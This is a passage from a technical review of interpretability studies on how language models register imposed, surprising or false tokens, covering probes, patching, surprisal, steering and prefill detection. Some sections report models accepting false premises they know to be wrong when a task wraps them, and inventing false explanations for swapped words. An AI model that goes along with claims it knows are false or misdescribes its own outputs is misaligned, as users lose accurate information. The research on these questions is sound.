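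If the measurements come from a final full stop, the starting row cannot explain why κ favours the wrong answer. Conformity can still explain it through attention, because a passage that has just recommended high-yield bonds makes the words "high-yield" more likely to recur.

The attention result depends even more on the input text. For the bond question, the deep keywords are "retired", "default", "risk", "inappropriate" and "retiree". Only "retired" occurs in the question, and the other four occur only in the right answer. The surface keywords are "8%", "return", "faster" and "growth". Only "8%" occurs in the question, and the other three occur only in the wrong answer. If the last token spread its attention evenly over the text and each keyword were counted once, α would be 5/6 (0.83) with the full right answer in place and 1/5 (0.20) with the full wrong answer. The measured gap of 0.62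 against 0.46 could therefore arise without any preference for the words that decide the question.

The keyword positions also refer to the question text, according to the appendix. If the models' input was only the question and one more token, "default" and "risk" were not in it and could not receive attention, so the measurement for this item compares only attention to "retired" with attention to "8%". Both runs contain those words, so the comparison would be fair, but it would show only that different last words attend to different earlier ones.

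### A patching result that should be impossible

Marín also patched activations from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2, the right token's score hardly recovered. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the average was −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones. In Mistral, the averages were 0.21 and 0.16. Mistral's recovery was higher on rule-based questions (0.32) than on neutral ones (−0.06), but Marín gives this difference little weight because the standard deviations were close to 1. In the revision, Marín concludes that no single layer stands out as the cause, and leaves open whether the processing is spread over many components or the method missed it.

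With single-token answers, however, recovery would have to be 1 at every layer for every question. The two runs would differ only at the last position, and the patch would make the state there identical too, so every layer above would compute what it computed in the right-answer run. A value near 0 means either that the patch went wrong or that the runs differ in more than their last token. Full-sentence answers would fit the second explanation, because patching the final full stop leaves the rest of the wrong answer in place for later layers to attend to.

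StableLM-2 did show recovery of about 1 at every depth, but Marín excluded it as an artefact because the software had pasted in states from the wrong layer, which already held nearly finished results. Part of the argument for excluding it, that a patch at the first layer cannot supply the later computation, fails for single-token answers, because the later layers carry out that computation on the pasted state. The exclusion is still reasonable, because average recovery as high as 1.38 indicates a fault. The patching therefore gives no usable evidence for or against a causal conflict signal. Interventions on a single direction within the state avoid this difficulty.

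### What the probes add

The probes provide better evidence. In LLaMA-2, their accuracy peaks at 0.85 about a third of the way up the layers and falls to 0.76 by the last one. Marín also trained probes on one subject and tested them on another, measuring how often a probe ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one. The averages were 0.87 for LLaMA-2, 0.84 for Mistral and 0.80 for StableLM-2, compared with 0.5 for chance. A probe that had only memorised drug names would fail on bonds, so right answers seem to have something in common across subjects.

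The classifier may be detecting which answer is more likely rather than which is true, a problem that affects most truth probes. The sample answers also differ in tone, since the right ones about drugs and bonds warn of a risk while the wrong ones reassure. Recommending treasury bonds to a retiree is also sound advice more than a true statement. The transfer scores vary widely, from 0.65 to 0.99 in Mistral. The average score within a single subject was 1.00, but a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can separate 200 of its own training examples under almost any labeling.

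### The model that showed nothing

Qwen2 1.5B showed essentially no effect in the first version. Its τ stayed above 0.99 in every layer, and both probe accuracy and κ stayed at 0.50. Because StableLM-2 showed effects at 1.6 billion parameters, Marín proposed a threshold between the two sizes, below which models lack the mechanisms for checking facts. The revision instead treats the Qwen2 result as a probable tokenizer artefact. Probe accuracy in the other six models, including one of about 1 billion parameters, peaked at 0.74 or higher, so there is little support left for the threshold.

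The tokenizer may not be the whole explanation. Qwen2 has 151,643 regular tokens according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), and a vocabulary that large usually means fewer split words. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) counted 26.6 tokens per English sentence for the related Qwen2.5, against 30.5 for LLaMA and 29.3 for Mistral. Even if the answers were split, the two states should not stay 99% alike through every layer, because attention would bring in information from the fragments that differ.

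Numerical overflow may also explain the Qwen2 result. Marín ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, and *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) describes attention scores in Qwen2 that grew too large for that format. That input had 5,676 tokens and Marín's questions are far shorter, so overflow is only a possibility here. But the first version of Marín's paper says the Qwen2 probe had only one valid layer, and the revision gives the same length ratio for Qwen2 at all four depths listed. These results look more like a failed measurement than evidence that the network responds the same way to true and false answers.

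### The same false claim, corrected or accepted

A true answer and a false one differ in wording as well as truth. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, avoid this problem by keeping the false claim the same and changing the text around it. The claim appears in a user's request rather than in the model's own answer, so this is not forced decoding, but the model is still processing a falsehood it did not generate.

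Their benchmark has 300 requests with a false premise. One is for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, though the car launched in 2012. Eight models objected to between 80 and 99% of these requests when given them on their own. Chen and colleagues then wrapped each request in an ordinary task, for instance by saying that the user was writing a literature review, asking for LaTeX output and telling the model to stick to what the user had outlined. They tried up to ten wrappings per premise and counted a correction as suppressed if the model fully complied under any of them. By that generous count, Qwen3.5-Plus dropped 19% of its corrections and GPT-5.1 dropped 90%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right launch date in response to the plain request but wrote about the car's public debut in 2008 in response to the wrapped one. A model that goes along with a false statement may therefore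 still have the correct fact stored.

Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states on the 134 premises that it corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they were wrapped. Averaged over the premise tokens, the hidden states in the two conditions had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) correlated at 0.96 across the two conditions, and output entropy at 0.90. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error in both conditions and fails later, when it selects a response.

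The causal mask makes much of this similarity inevitable, because it prevents later text from affecting the hidden states of earlier tokens. In the printed examples, a sentence about the user comes before the premise, and the instructions about format, length and scope come after it. Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of the wrapping separately on six models. On average, the background about the user raised full compliance by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 8.9 points for a length limit and 10.1 for an instruction to stay within the task. So the parts that change the model's behaviour most usually cannot affect the states being compared.

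A larger gap is that the false request has no true version to compare it with. The same sentence, read twice in nearly the same context, will produce nearly the same hidden states whether it is true or false, even in an untrained network. Showing that the model registers the error would take a second request that gives the launch year as 2012, and a difference between the two requests at the year. Averaging over the whole request makes such a difference harder to find, because only one word is wrong. The correlations have a similar weakness, because requests with rarer names and odder phrases will be more surprising in both conditions, which is enough to produce a correlation. A correlation would also stay at 1 if the wrapping halved every value, so it cannot show that surprise was equal in the two conditions.

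Attention did differ between the conditions. Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the prompt to each token of the premise. The wrapped premise received about 0.6 times as much attention as the bare one in layers 3 to 11, and 2 to 2.3 times as much in layers 19 to 27. They infer that the task draws attention away from the false claim while the model is selecting a response, and that attention returns too late to affect the response.

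These ratios depend on a correction for length. Chen and colleagues divide each attention value by what a token would get if attention were spread evenly, which is less in a longer prompt. Suppose the bare prompt has 25 tokens and the wrapped one has 55. If the last token gave each premise token the same raw attention in both, the corrected ratio would be 55/25, or 2.2, which is within the range they report for the late layers. The correction raises the ratio, so it can't explain the low ratio in the early layers. That low ratio could still come from distance, because the formatting instructions at the end of the wrapped prompt separate the premise from the last token.

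In the middle layers, the states at the last token separate clearly into two groups. But the model corrected every bare prompt in this sample and complied with every wrapped one, so the separation may reflect whether the model intends to correct or comply, or only the kind of prompt. Comparing wrapped versions of the same premise, some corrected and some not, would distinguish these explanations. Steering with the average difference between the groups at layer 11 restored full or partial corrections in 58.2% of the 134 cases, so this direction influences whether the model objects. This doesn't show that the model had already marked the claim as false while reading it. The model could be checking the claim only when it prepares to answer, much as Llama-3.1-70B delayed its comparison in the authorship test by Asvin G. and Lindsey.

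### Drift as misleading text accumulates

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tracked the internal states of six models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, as they added unhelpful text to the context. After a baseline round on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, they added one snippet in each of 15 further rounds. One series used relevant snippets that were mostly accurate with a few subtle errors, and the other used irrelevant ones. In each round they compared the final hidden state and the attention pattern with the baseline. They report that drift from the baseline grows along with the rate of hallucination, levels off after five to seven rounds, and ends in "attention locking", after which errors are hard to correct.

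The hidden states do not follow this description closely. In Llama3-8B with relevant snippets, the cosine distance from the baseline was 0.19 after one round, 0.24 after three and 0.21 after fifteen. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with irrelevant snippets, the state moved back towards the baseline, from a distance of 0.14 after one round to 0.06 after nine, while the measured hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%.

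The evidence for locking is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two attention patterns differ, settled at about 0.69 in all six models. With natural logarithms, its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. Wei and colleagues compared patterns of different lengths by padding the shorter one with near-zero values, so as the prompt grows, most of the attention falls on positions where the baseline has almost none. The divergence then approaches its maximum regardless of the text's content. Attention entropy also rises with length, by up to 2.77 nats when a prompt becomes sixteen times as long. In addition, all ten figures on answer quality and hallucination in the last round are identical to four decimal places for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests a copying error.

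Wei and colleagues describe the irrelevant snippets in one place as misleading and in another as true but unrelated to the question. If they were true, harmless filler produced practically the same divergence by the last round (0.6916) as the subtly false snippets did (0.6913).

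## Surprisal and entropy after an imposed token

After an imposed token, researchers usually measure the entropy of the model's next prediction or the surprisal of the words that follow. These numbers are easier to compare across runs with different text than hidden states are, because each has a fixed meaning. Both are calculated from the output probabilities, so a change in either is a change in the model's behaviour, though it can have causes other than a conflict.

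### One appended token

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. They took a fixed context and recorded the entropy H of the model's forecast. Then they appended one token, which had surprisal S under that forecast, and recorded the entropy H′ of the next forecast. In one context, the appended tokens included "were" (the model's first choice), "lived" (another likely word) and "built" (less likely but still plausible). Only the appended word differed between these runs. Across many contexts, a straight line described the results approximately:

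ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

Here ΔH is H′ − H, so the left side is the relative change in entropy. Dividing the excess surprise, S − H, by H expresses it as a multiple of the surprisal expected under the model's forecast. The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. When tokens come from the model's forecast, S averages out to H and the first term averages zero, so β is also the average relative change in entropy from one token to the next.

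The table applies the equation to the capital of Australia example, where H was 0.39 nats. The values of a and β are invented, with a fixed at 0.1 and β set to either 0 or −0.4.

| Appended token | S | (S − H)/H | H′ if β = 0 | H′ if β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.11 | −0.7 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Sydney | 3.00 | 6.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| inland | 3.00 | 6.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| scarf | 13.8 | 34 | 1.74 | 1.58 |

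The rows for "Sydney" and "inland" are identical because the equation has no term for whether a token makes the sentence true. The row for "scarf" is an extrapolation, because Asvin G. and Lindsey drew their tokens from the model's own next-token predictions and so tested plausible words.

They fitted the line under three conditions: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about to answer one of 20 chat prompts, the same model reading 50 passages of web text without chat formatting, and the pretrained base model reading the same passages. The slope was similar in all three. The intercept was close to zero for both models on web text and strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token no more surprising than expected. Pretraining alone therefore seems to produce the response to surprise, and the chat setting adds a separate fall in entropy.

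Dividing both sides by H creates a statistical risk. Two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even when their numerators are unrelated, because a context with a very small H makes both of them large. Multiplying through by H gives a plainer version:

H′ ≈ a · S + (1 + β − a) · H

The next entropy is then a weighted sum of the last token's surprisal and the previous entropy. H is constant within one context, so a slope across the twenty tokens appended to that context cannot come from the shared denominator. In the steering experiment, pushing hidden states along a surprise direction changed the output entropy, which also suggests that the effect is real.

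Entropy can rise after an imposed token even if the model does not treat the token as a mistake. A surprising token is evidence that the model's prediction was wrong about what kind of text this is, so a good predictor would then spread its probability more widely, even if the unexpected word were true.

### The model's own text and text from elsewhere

The same study also found that, across whole passages, post-trained models had three to four times lower output entropy on text they had written than on text from other sources. Pretrained models showed no such gap. This makes sense because a perfect predictor of human text would write text with the same statistics, so its average entropy would be the same on both.

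The gap was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, were enough to produce it. The low entropy was concentrated in the assistant's turns and was strongest when the model answered as its default character rather than as one assigned by a system prompt.

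Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the gap as implicit recognition of the model's own text, but attribute part of it to surprise. Text from elsewhere contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and each one tends to raise the entropy of the next prediction. Pretrained models can show a similar effect. When the base version of Llama-3.1-70B sampled from its full next-token distribution, its entropy stayed roughly flat as it wrote. At lower temperatures, which favour likelier tokens, entropy fell as unsurprising tokens accumulated.

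Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, also found that uncertainty usually falls as an answer goes on. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which can be read as the effective number of possible next tokens. An entropy of 0.39 nats corresponds to about 1.5 tokens. The decline appeared in both pretrained and post-trained models, even after a prompt of random characters, and they regard it as a general tendency of models that condition on their own output. Their sampling method may explain part of the decline, because they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which removes the surprising ones. By the equation above, this should lower the entropy whoever wrote the text.

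They then replaced the start of the text with random tokens. In both pretrained and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped, then fell as the model continued in its own words. Unexpected text can therefore raise entropy temporarily, even without post-training.

Post-training mainly lowers the branching factor overall. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor in story writing by 42% and DPO cut it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO made the larger cut (26%, against 15% for fine-tuning). These figures cover only text that the models wrote, so they show when the models became more confident but not how they responded to text from elsewhere. Post-training also made the branching factor fall more steeply at the start of an answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured their chat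 condition only at the start of answers, so its negative intercept may partly reflect how answers begin rather than chat in general.

### Prefills on another topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same foreign words in two settings. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and a version that asks about haggis. The open prompts should leave the topic undecided, but the post-trained model's choices were much more concentrated than the base model's. Across 50 answers to each prompt, it named fewer topics and gave its most common one more often. It seems to select a topic before it writes its first token.

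The researchers then took the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them after each prompt in the pair. They averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300 of the answer. In all eight subjects, entropy was higher after the open prompt, where the prefill conflicted with the topic the model would probably have chosen. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the plot caption, abstract and discussion are all consistent with it.) The inserted words were identical in both runs and came from the model, so neither their style nor their wording can explain the difference.

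However, the prompts differed, and an invitation to think of any food may lead to a less predictable answer than a request to describe haggis, whatever the first words are. The base model's entropy was lower after the open prompt, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a choice the model had not yet made. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the base model also answers prompts very differently. A stronger control would follow the open prompt with a prefill on the topic the model was about to choose.

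The prefill also contained no error, since the request was to think of a food and haggis is one. The rise therefore indicates a clash with what the model would have said rather than with a fact.

### Replacing every "the"

Cetoli's benchmark tests a cruder kind of interference on a much larger scale. Nineteen open-weight models, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions while a program replaced every "the" they wrote. The replacement was either the name of one of 100 everyday objects, such as "scarf" or "canoe", or the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Pairing each question with each replacement gave 10,100 trials per model. In up to 15% of trials, depending on the model, the answer never contained "the", so the program changed nothing.

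A jury of three language models then labeled the replies by majority vote, and a reply could receive more than one of the four labels. A reply was "flagged" if it remarked that a word was out of place, "corrected" if it still gave the right answer, and "derailed" if it became incoherent, repeated itself or fixated on the odd word. It was "switch aware" only if it explicitly stated that one word had replaced another. The table gives the results for five of the models, with the rises in nats.

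| Model | Flagged | Corrected | Derailed | Rise in surprisal | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 48% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 32% | 82% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 12% | 97% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 28% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 36% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Flagging ranged from 1% to 46%, and derailment from 62% to 97%. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies were switch aware, most of them from Qwen2.5-14B, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally, while commenting on it is a separate ability many of them lack.

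The figures support a separation between the rise in surprisal and the flagging rate. Their correlation across the 19 models is about −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The rise in surprisal has a higher correlation with derailment, at 0.43, but this drops to about 0.12 without gpt-oss-20B. Model family predicts flagging better than size does, and the five models that flagged most all belong to the Qwen2.5 family or derive from it.

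When models did comment on the odd word, they usually gave a false explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B treated "doormat" as a typo in the user's question. Even the few replies classed as switch-aware are doubtful. In one, Qwen2.5-72B listed the days of the week, found "hammock" where a day was missing, and wrote that it should be replaced with "Sunday". The jury counted this as awareness, but the model called the word a typo and did not mention that anything had been swapped.

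The phrase "Mandela effect" was meant to hint that something was wrong. Flagging rose from 16% to 22% on average, and derailment rose more, from 78% to 89%. Individual models moved in opposite directions, with Qwen2.5-14B rising from 46% to 78% and Qwen2.5-72B falling from 45% to 10%.

### How much the rise in surprisal shows

The models in this benchmark always wrote their most probable token. The surprisal of the words after a swap is therefore the surprisal of the model's own first choices, and it rises when the model becomes less confident in them. A rise of 0.54 nats means the probability of the first choice fell, on a geometric average, to 58% of its previous level. For the smallest rise, 0.06 nats, it fell to 94%. Entropy also measures the model's confidence, so the two rises are hardly independent evidence. Cetoli computed entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens, which caps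 it at ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and would understate the rise where a swap had spread probability across the most tokens.

The baseline is a larger problem. It is an average over the whole unaltered answer, and the eight tokens after a swap can differ from that average for reasons other than the swap. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls through an answer, so early windows tend to be above the average and late ones below it. The words after "the" may also be harder to predict than the average word, since a noun often comes next. An experimenter could measure this bias without generating new text by taking the same eight-token windows after every "the" in the unaltered answers. If those windows are already 0.1 nats above the average, the smallest reported rises are not evidence that the swap had an effect.

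Yang and colleagues ran a related test with a matched comparison. They gave a model a task, a partial plan and one feedback message, which reported expected progress, reported an event that ruined part of the plan, or consisted of random noise. The branching factor was higher after both kinds of unexpected message than after the expected one, though the increase was smaller in heavily post-trained models. The news that part of the plan had failed was true within the task, so this result also shows that uncertainty can rise after a true statement.

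Repeating the swap also makes average surprisal hard to interpret. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token already in the context becomes more probable later on, even if it is random and irrelevant. They call this contextual entrainment. The tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 and became 10 to 100 times more probable, which lowers their surprisal by 2.3 to 4.6 nats. The second "scarf" in an answer should therefore have lower surprisal than the first. By the sixth, the model may be predicting "scarf" wherever "the" belongs, and if the answer has collapsed into a loop, the repetition itself makes the text predictable. An answer that has become incoherent can instead raise surprisal for reasons unrelated to the latest swap. The average mixes all these cases, but results for the first swap alone would avoid most of the problem.

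The benchmark contains no false claims. "Scarf capital of Australia is Canberra" is ungrammatical, but it gives the right capital. None of the 100 objects is an answer to any of the questions, so the swaps test how models respond to out-of-place words, much as random-token controls do. Replacing the answer with a plausible wrong one, once per reply, would come closer to forcing a false continuation.

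### When earlier text hides the clash

A random object stands out from its context, but an error is harder to detect when the wrong word already appears in the text, as experiments with short Dutch stories show. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used material from studies of human readers, who sometimes accept an incoherent story because an earlier detail resembles what comes next. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion.

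In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit and leaves another. Every version ends with her eating an apple "again" the next morning, which makes sense only if the fruit she ate before was an apple. The researchers supplied every word, so "apple" in the last sentence is an imposed token, and its surprisal depends on the story before it. The table gives results in bits for two Dutch models, GEITje (7 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million), averaged over 36 sets of stories. The values cover the three Dutch words for "ate an apple", or their equivalent in other stories.

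| Megan ate | She did not eat | "Again ... an apple" is | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | coherent | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| an apple | a pear | coherent | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| a pear | an apple | incoherent | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| a pear | a pear | incoherent | 19.4 | 16.4 |

The four versions fall in this order for all ten models that Takmaz and colleagues tested. The two incoherent stories are equally wrong about what Megan ate, but mentioning the apple she did not eat lowers GEITje's surprisal from 19.4 to 10.7 bits, which makes the words more than 400 times as probable. Some of the clash remains, since the misleading version is still 4.5 bits more surprising than the coherent story with the same two fruits.

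The smaller model's surprisal differs by only about one bit between those two stories. In a second set of stories, with two characters in place of a negation, GPT-Neo's surprisal was 11.4 bits for the coherent version and 11.5 for the misleading one, too close for a detector with a surprisal threshold to tell them apart. Surprisal also predicted how long people looked at these words, so it tracks reading difficulty, even when readers are fooled.

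Entrainment probably explains much of this, since "apple" occurs earlier in the misleading story but not in the last one. A 10- to 100-fold rise in probability lowers surprisal by 3.3 to 6.6 bits, somewhat less than the 8.8-bit drop in GEITje. The comparison is rough because Niu and colleagues used other models, and their distracting words came from separate sentences rather than the same story.

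The distracting text can also be true. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes how a true but irrelevant fact can raise the probability of "Tokyo" when the right answer is "Beijing". In an example from *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the context states that Paris is part of France, and the question is which country Tokyo is in. The whole sentence about Paris becomes much more probable as an answer, and "Tokyo is part of Japan" becomes less probable.

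False statements, however, have a stronger effect than true ones. Niu and colleagues told models either that Japan is in Asia or that it is in Africa, and then asked where Greece is. The false statement raised the score of "Africa" by more than the true one raised the score of "Asia". The output therefore responds differently to a false statement, but the difference is a greater tendency to repeat the false word. An equally unlikely true statement might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test one. In forced decoding, imposing "Sydney" once should therefore make a later "Sydney" less surprising, even though the second mention is just as false.

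### Attention entropy

Takmaz and colleagues also looked inside the models at the spread of attention. A transformer layer runs several attention operations side by side, and each of these is an attention head with its own weights. At the word "again", they took the weights wⱼ that a head gave to the earlier words, rescaled them to add up to one, and computed

attention entropy = −Σ wⱼ log₂ wⱼ

The entropy is 0 bits if the head attends to a single word and 3 bits if it spreads its attention evenly over eight. The stories in a set differ by only a word or two, so comparing them avoids the effect of text length that distorted Wei and colleagues' measurements. Wide attention does not necessarily indicate confusion, because a head may need to gather information from many words.

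In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads that differed most between the two incoherent stories were mostly in the upper half of the layers. In EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, the strongest differences were in the middle layers. But at "again", the models have not yet read "apple", so attention there cannot reflect a clash with it. The earlier text mentions a pear and an apple in one story and two pears in the other, so these heads may respond to whether the same fruit appears twice.

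The team then switched off the 25 heads with the largest differences, and surprisal changed in every version except the one with two pears. Takmaz and colleagues infer that the heads track what "again" refers back to, whether the link is genuine or illusory. Copying would produce the same pattern, because the version with two pears is the only one in which "apple" does not occur earlier. Twenty-five heads are about 6.5% of the 384 in a standard medium GPT-2, which is within the 3 to 10% that Niu and colleagues found responsible for entrainment in their models.

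The same heads mattered in the stories with two characters, where surprisal, as before, stayed about the same only when the final word was new to the text. In a third set, built on "also" instead of "again", surprisal changed in all four versions. This could mean the heads do more than copy, but they may still have had something to copy, because the printed example ends in "businessman" after earlier mentions of "businesswoman", and the two words share their first half in Dutch.

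A linear probe on the final layer correctly identified which of the four versions the model had read in 23 of 32 cases (72%, against 25% for guessing). The sample is small, and the accuracy is probably an overestimate because the researchers chose the training length that scored best on the test stories. The probe mostly erred by confusing the coherent versions with the misleading one. The hidden states therefore contain information about how the last sentence relates to the earlier ones, but this could be just which earlier words match the final word. Attention entropy helped locate heads that influence surprisal, but it did not show that any of them detects an error.

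### Wrong words that fit the topic

A word can seem likely because it suits the topic, even if it has not appeared before. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences about impossible events with sentences about merely unusual ones. In one pair, a car is "given a parking ticket by the brake" or "by the explorer". Only an explorer could conceivably write a parking ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars.

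On pairs like this one, every model tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, performed at or below chance, giving the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the impossible word was also unrelated to the topic. Among ten Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none rose above chance on the difficult pairs at any stage of training, although their scores on the other comparisons improved. All the models had only been pretrained, and the English test had just 154 pairs, all with a lifeless object doing something only a living being can do.

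This weakness matters for forced falsehoods because plausible wrong answers nearly always fit the topic. "Sydney" is far more closely related to Australia than "scarf" is, and any mention of Sydney in the question would lower its surprisal further. Surprisal and entropy are therefore good for detecting out-of-place words and prefills that depart from what the model was about to generate. They detect a false answer only when the model already assigned it a low probability, and an unexpected true answer produces the same signal. With a popular misconception, the correct answer may even have higher surprisal than the false one.

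## Experiments that alter the model's internal states

Probe accuracy and a rise in entropy are only correlational evidence, so the internal state they reflect may not influence what the model does next. To test whether it does, researchers have to change that state and measure the output. Marín's patching of whole hidden states was inconclusive, but more selective changes inside Llama-3.1-70B and Anthropic's Claude models have been more informative.

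### A perfect detector with the wrong effect

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe on the last token of the question distinguished the two groups perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onwards. The probe could have relied on odd-looking names, but one attention head also separated obscure real subjects from familiar ones almost perfectly. Gemma still made up answers to about 70% of a similar set of invented questions.

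Galeone and colleagues took the direction from Gemma's average hidden state for real subjects to its average for invented ones, and added it to the hidden states. Gemma then refused less often and made up more answers, although the change might be expected to increase refusals. Amplifying a feature that fires for unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, did not affect refusals. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated real from invented subjects also had no effect. A direction built from the output vocabulary, favouring cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", worked better and cut made-up answers to about 40%.

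They also measured the gap using the cosine between this vocabulary direction and one that produces refusals. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, where 1 would mean that the two directions coincide. But both directions come from short word lists that share "I", "The" and "It". This overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 if the words' output vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, so the steering results are better evidence than the cosine. In Gemma, a single direction both identified and switched off another behaviour, wrapping JSON in code formatting.

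### Steering along surprise

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has readable directions of both kinds, with and without an effect, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found by steering it. To find a representation of surprise, they sorted hidden states by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, divided them into bins and averaged the states in each bin. The averages form a curve that runs in order from low surprise to high. The researchers then shifted the states in layers 0 to 39, half of the network, towards one bin at a time:

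new state = old state + ½ × (bin average − overall average)

The text stayed the same, so any change in the next prediction came from the shift in the model's internal state. Steering towards high-surprise bins raised output entropy, and steering towards low-surprise bins lowered it. The change was roughly as large as the bin's own value in nats. Averages from the model's own chat answers and from the base model both had this effect, even though the two sets point in nearly unrelated directions.

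A second set of averages came from sorting the states by the entropy of the prediction they were about to produce. Steering with these averages towards targets from 0 to 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text, even though they encode entropy and so should control it at least as well as the first set. The effect was far smaller than with the first set, though the two tests are not exactly comparable because this one used a stronger push (1.5 times the distance to the bin) but only 17 layers.

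Strong steering in almost any direction can disrupt a network and make its predictions less certain, so a rise in entropy alone would prove little. The fall in entropy under low-surprise steering is harder to explain as disruption. It suggests that later computation uses this representation to adjust the model's confidence.

Steering shows that changing the surprise representation is enough to change entropy. It does not show that this is why entropy rises after a forced "Sydney", since other mechanisms could have the same effect. An experimenter could test this by forcing the word, holding the surprise directions at their usual values and checking whether entropy still rises. The steering also does not test whether the model registers falsehood, because "inland" and "Sydney" belong in the same surprise bin.

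### Replacing the cached question

Entropy is an indirect sign of recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer, then looked for the cause of its judgment by editing its key-value cache. Overwriting the entries for the user's question leaves the visible text unchanged, but later positions then attend to a different question.

The prompts were the eight pairs from their entropy experiment, such as the open request about a food and the specific one about haggis. The two versions in a pair have the same number of tokens, so their cache entries line up. A system prompt told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written its opening words. Llama had to answer the question, check the answer for unnatural phrasing or changes of style, and end with a verdict. According to Wang and colleagues, such warnings make models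 detect more prefills but also raise more false alarms.

In both tests, Llama received the open prompt, and the researchers later replaced its cache entries with those of the specific one.

| Test | Opening words | Verdict before the patch | Verdict after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing a false alarm | Llama's own | not prefilled | "prefilled" in 8 of 8 subjects, for at least one patch time |
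| Suppressing a detection | prefilled, on the specific topic | "prefilled", with probability 0.56 to 0.99 | probability of "prefilled" 0.16 for the chemical element, below 0.01 for the other four subjects |

The first row uses a lenient criterion, counting a subject as a success if the patch worked from at least one of several starting points. Starting at the first generated token worked in five of the eight subjects. The second row covers food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology, the subjects in which a prefill of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection to begin with.

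Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores an intended topic in the cache entries for the user's tokens and compares its answer with that topic. However, those entries also contain the question. After the first kind of patch, later positions read a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about some other food. A reader who knew nothing of Llama's plans would also suspect tampering. After the second kind, the request and the answer are both about haggis, so nothing looks wrong. The patches therefore show that the verdict depends on comparing the answer with what the cache holds for the user's turn, which could be a plan or just the request.

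The reasons Llama gives do not reliably show how this comparison works. In one published example, it correctly reported a prefill and explained that its first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic" than usual. But the patches reversed verdicts without changing the answer's wording, so style cannot be the only factor.

### Why the verdict needs a mechanism of its own

The patch still reversed Llama's verdict when it began after the answer was complete, just as Llama started to analyse what it had written. This late patch left the hidden states at the answer's tokens unchanged, including any trace of surprise at the prefilled words. Llama therefore cannot simply be reading out a signal stored when it processed those words. It makes the comparison, or at least the part that decides the verdict, when it has to give the verdict. Entropy, by contrast, responds to surprise at each token, whether or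 not anyone asks about prefills.

The late comparison could still use the surprise directions, for example by recomputing how unexpected the topic was. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey computed the attention output at each layer with the original cache and again with the patched one, then took the difference. They split this difference into the part within the directions encoding surprise and entropy and the part outside them. Adding only the part within these directions did not change the verdict, while adding only the part outside them reproduced the patch's full effect.

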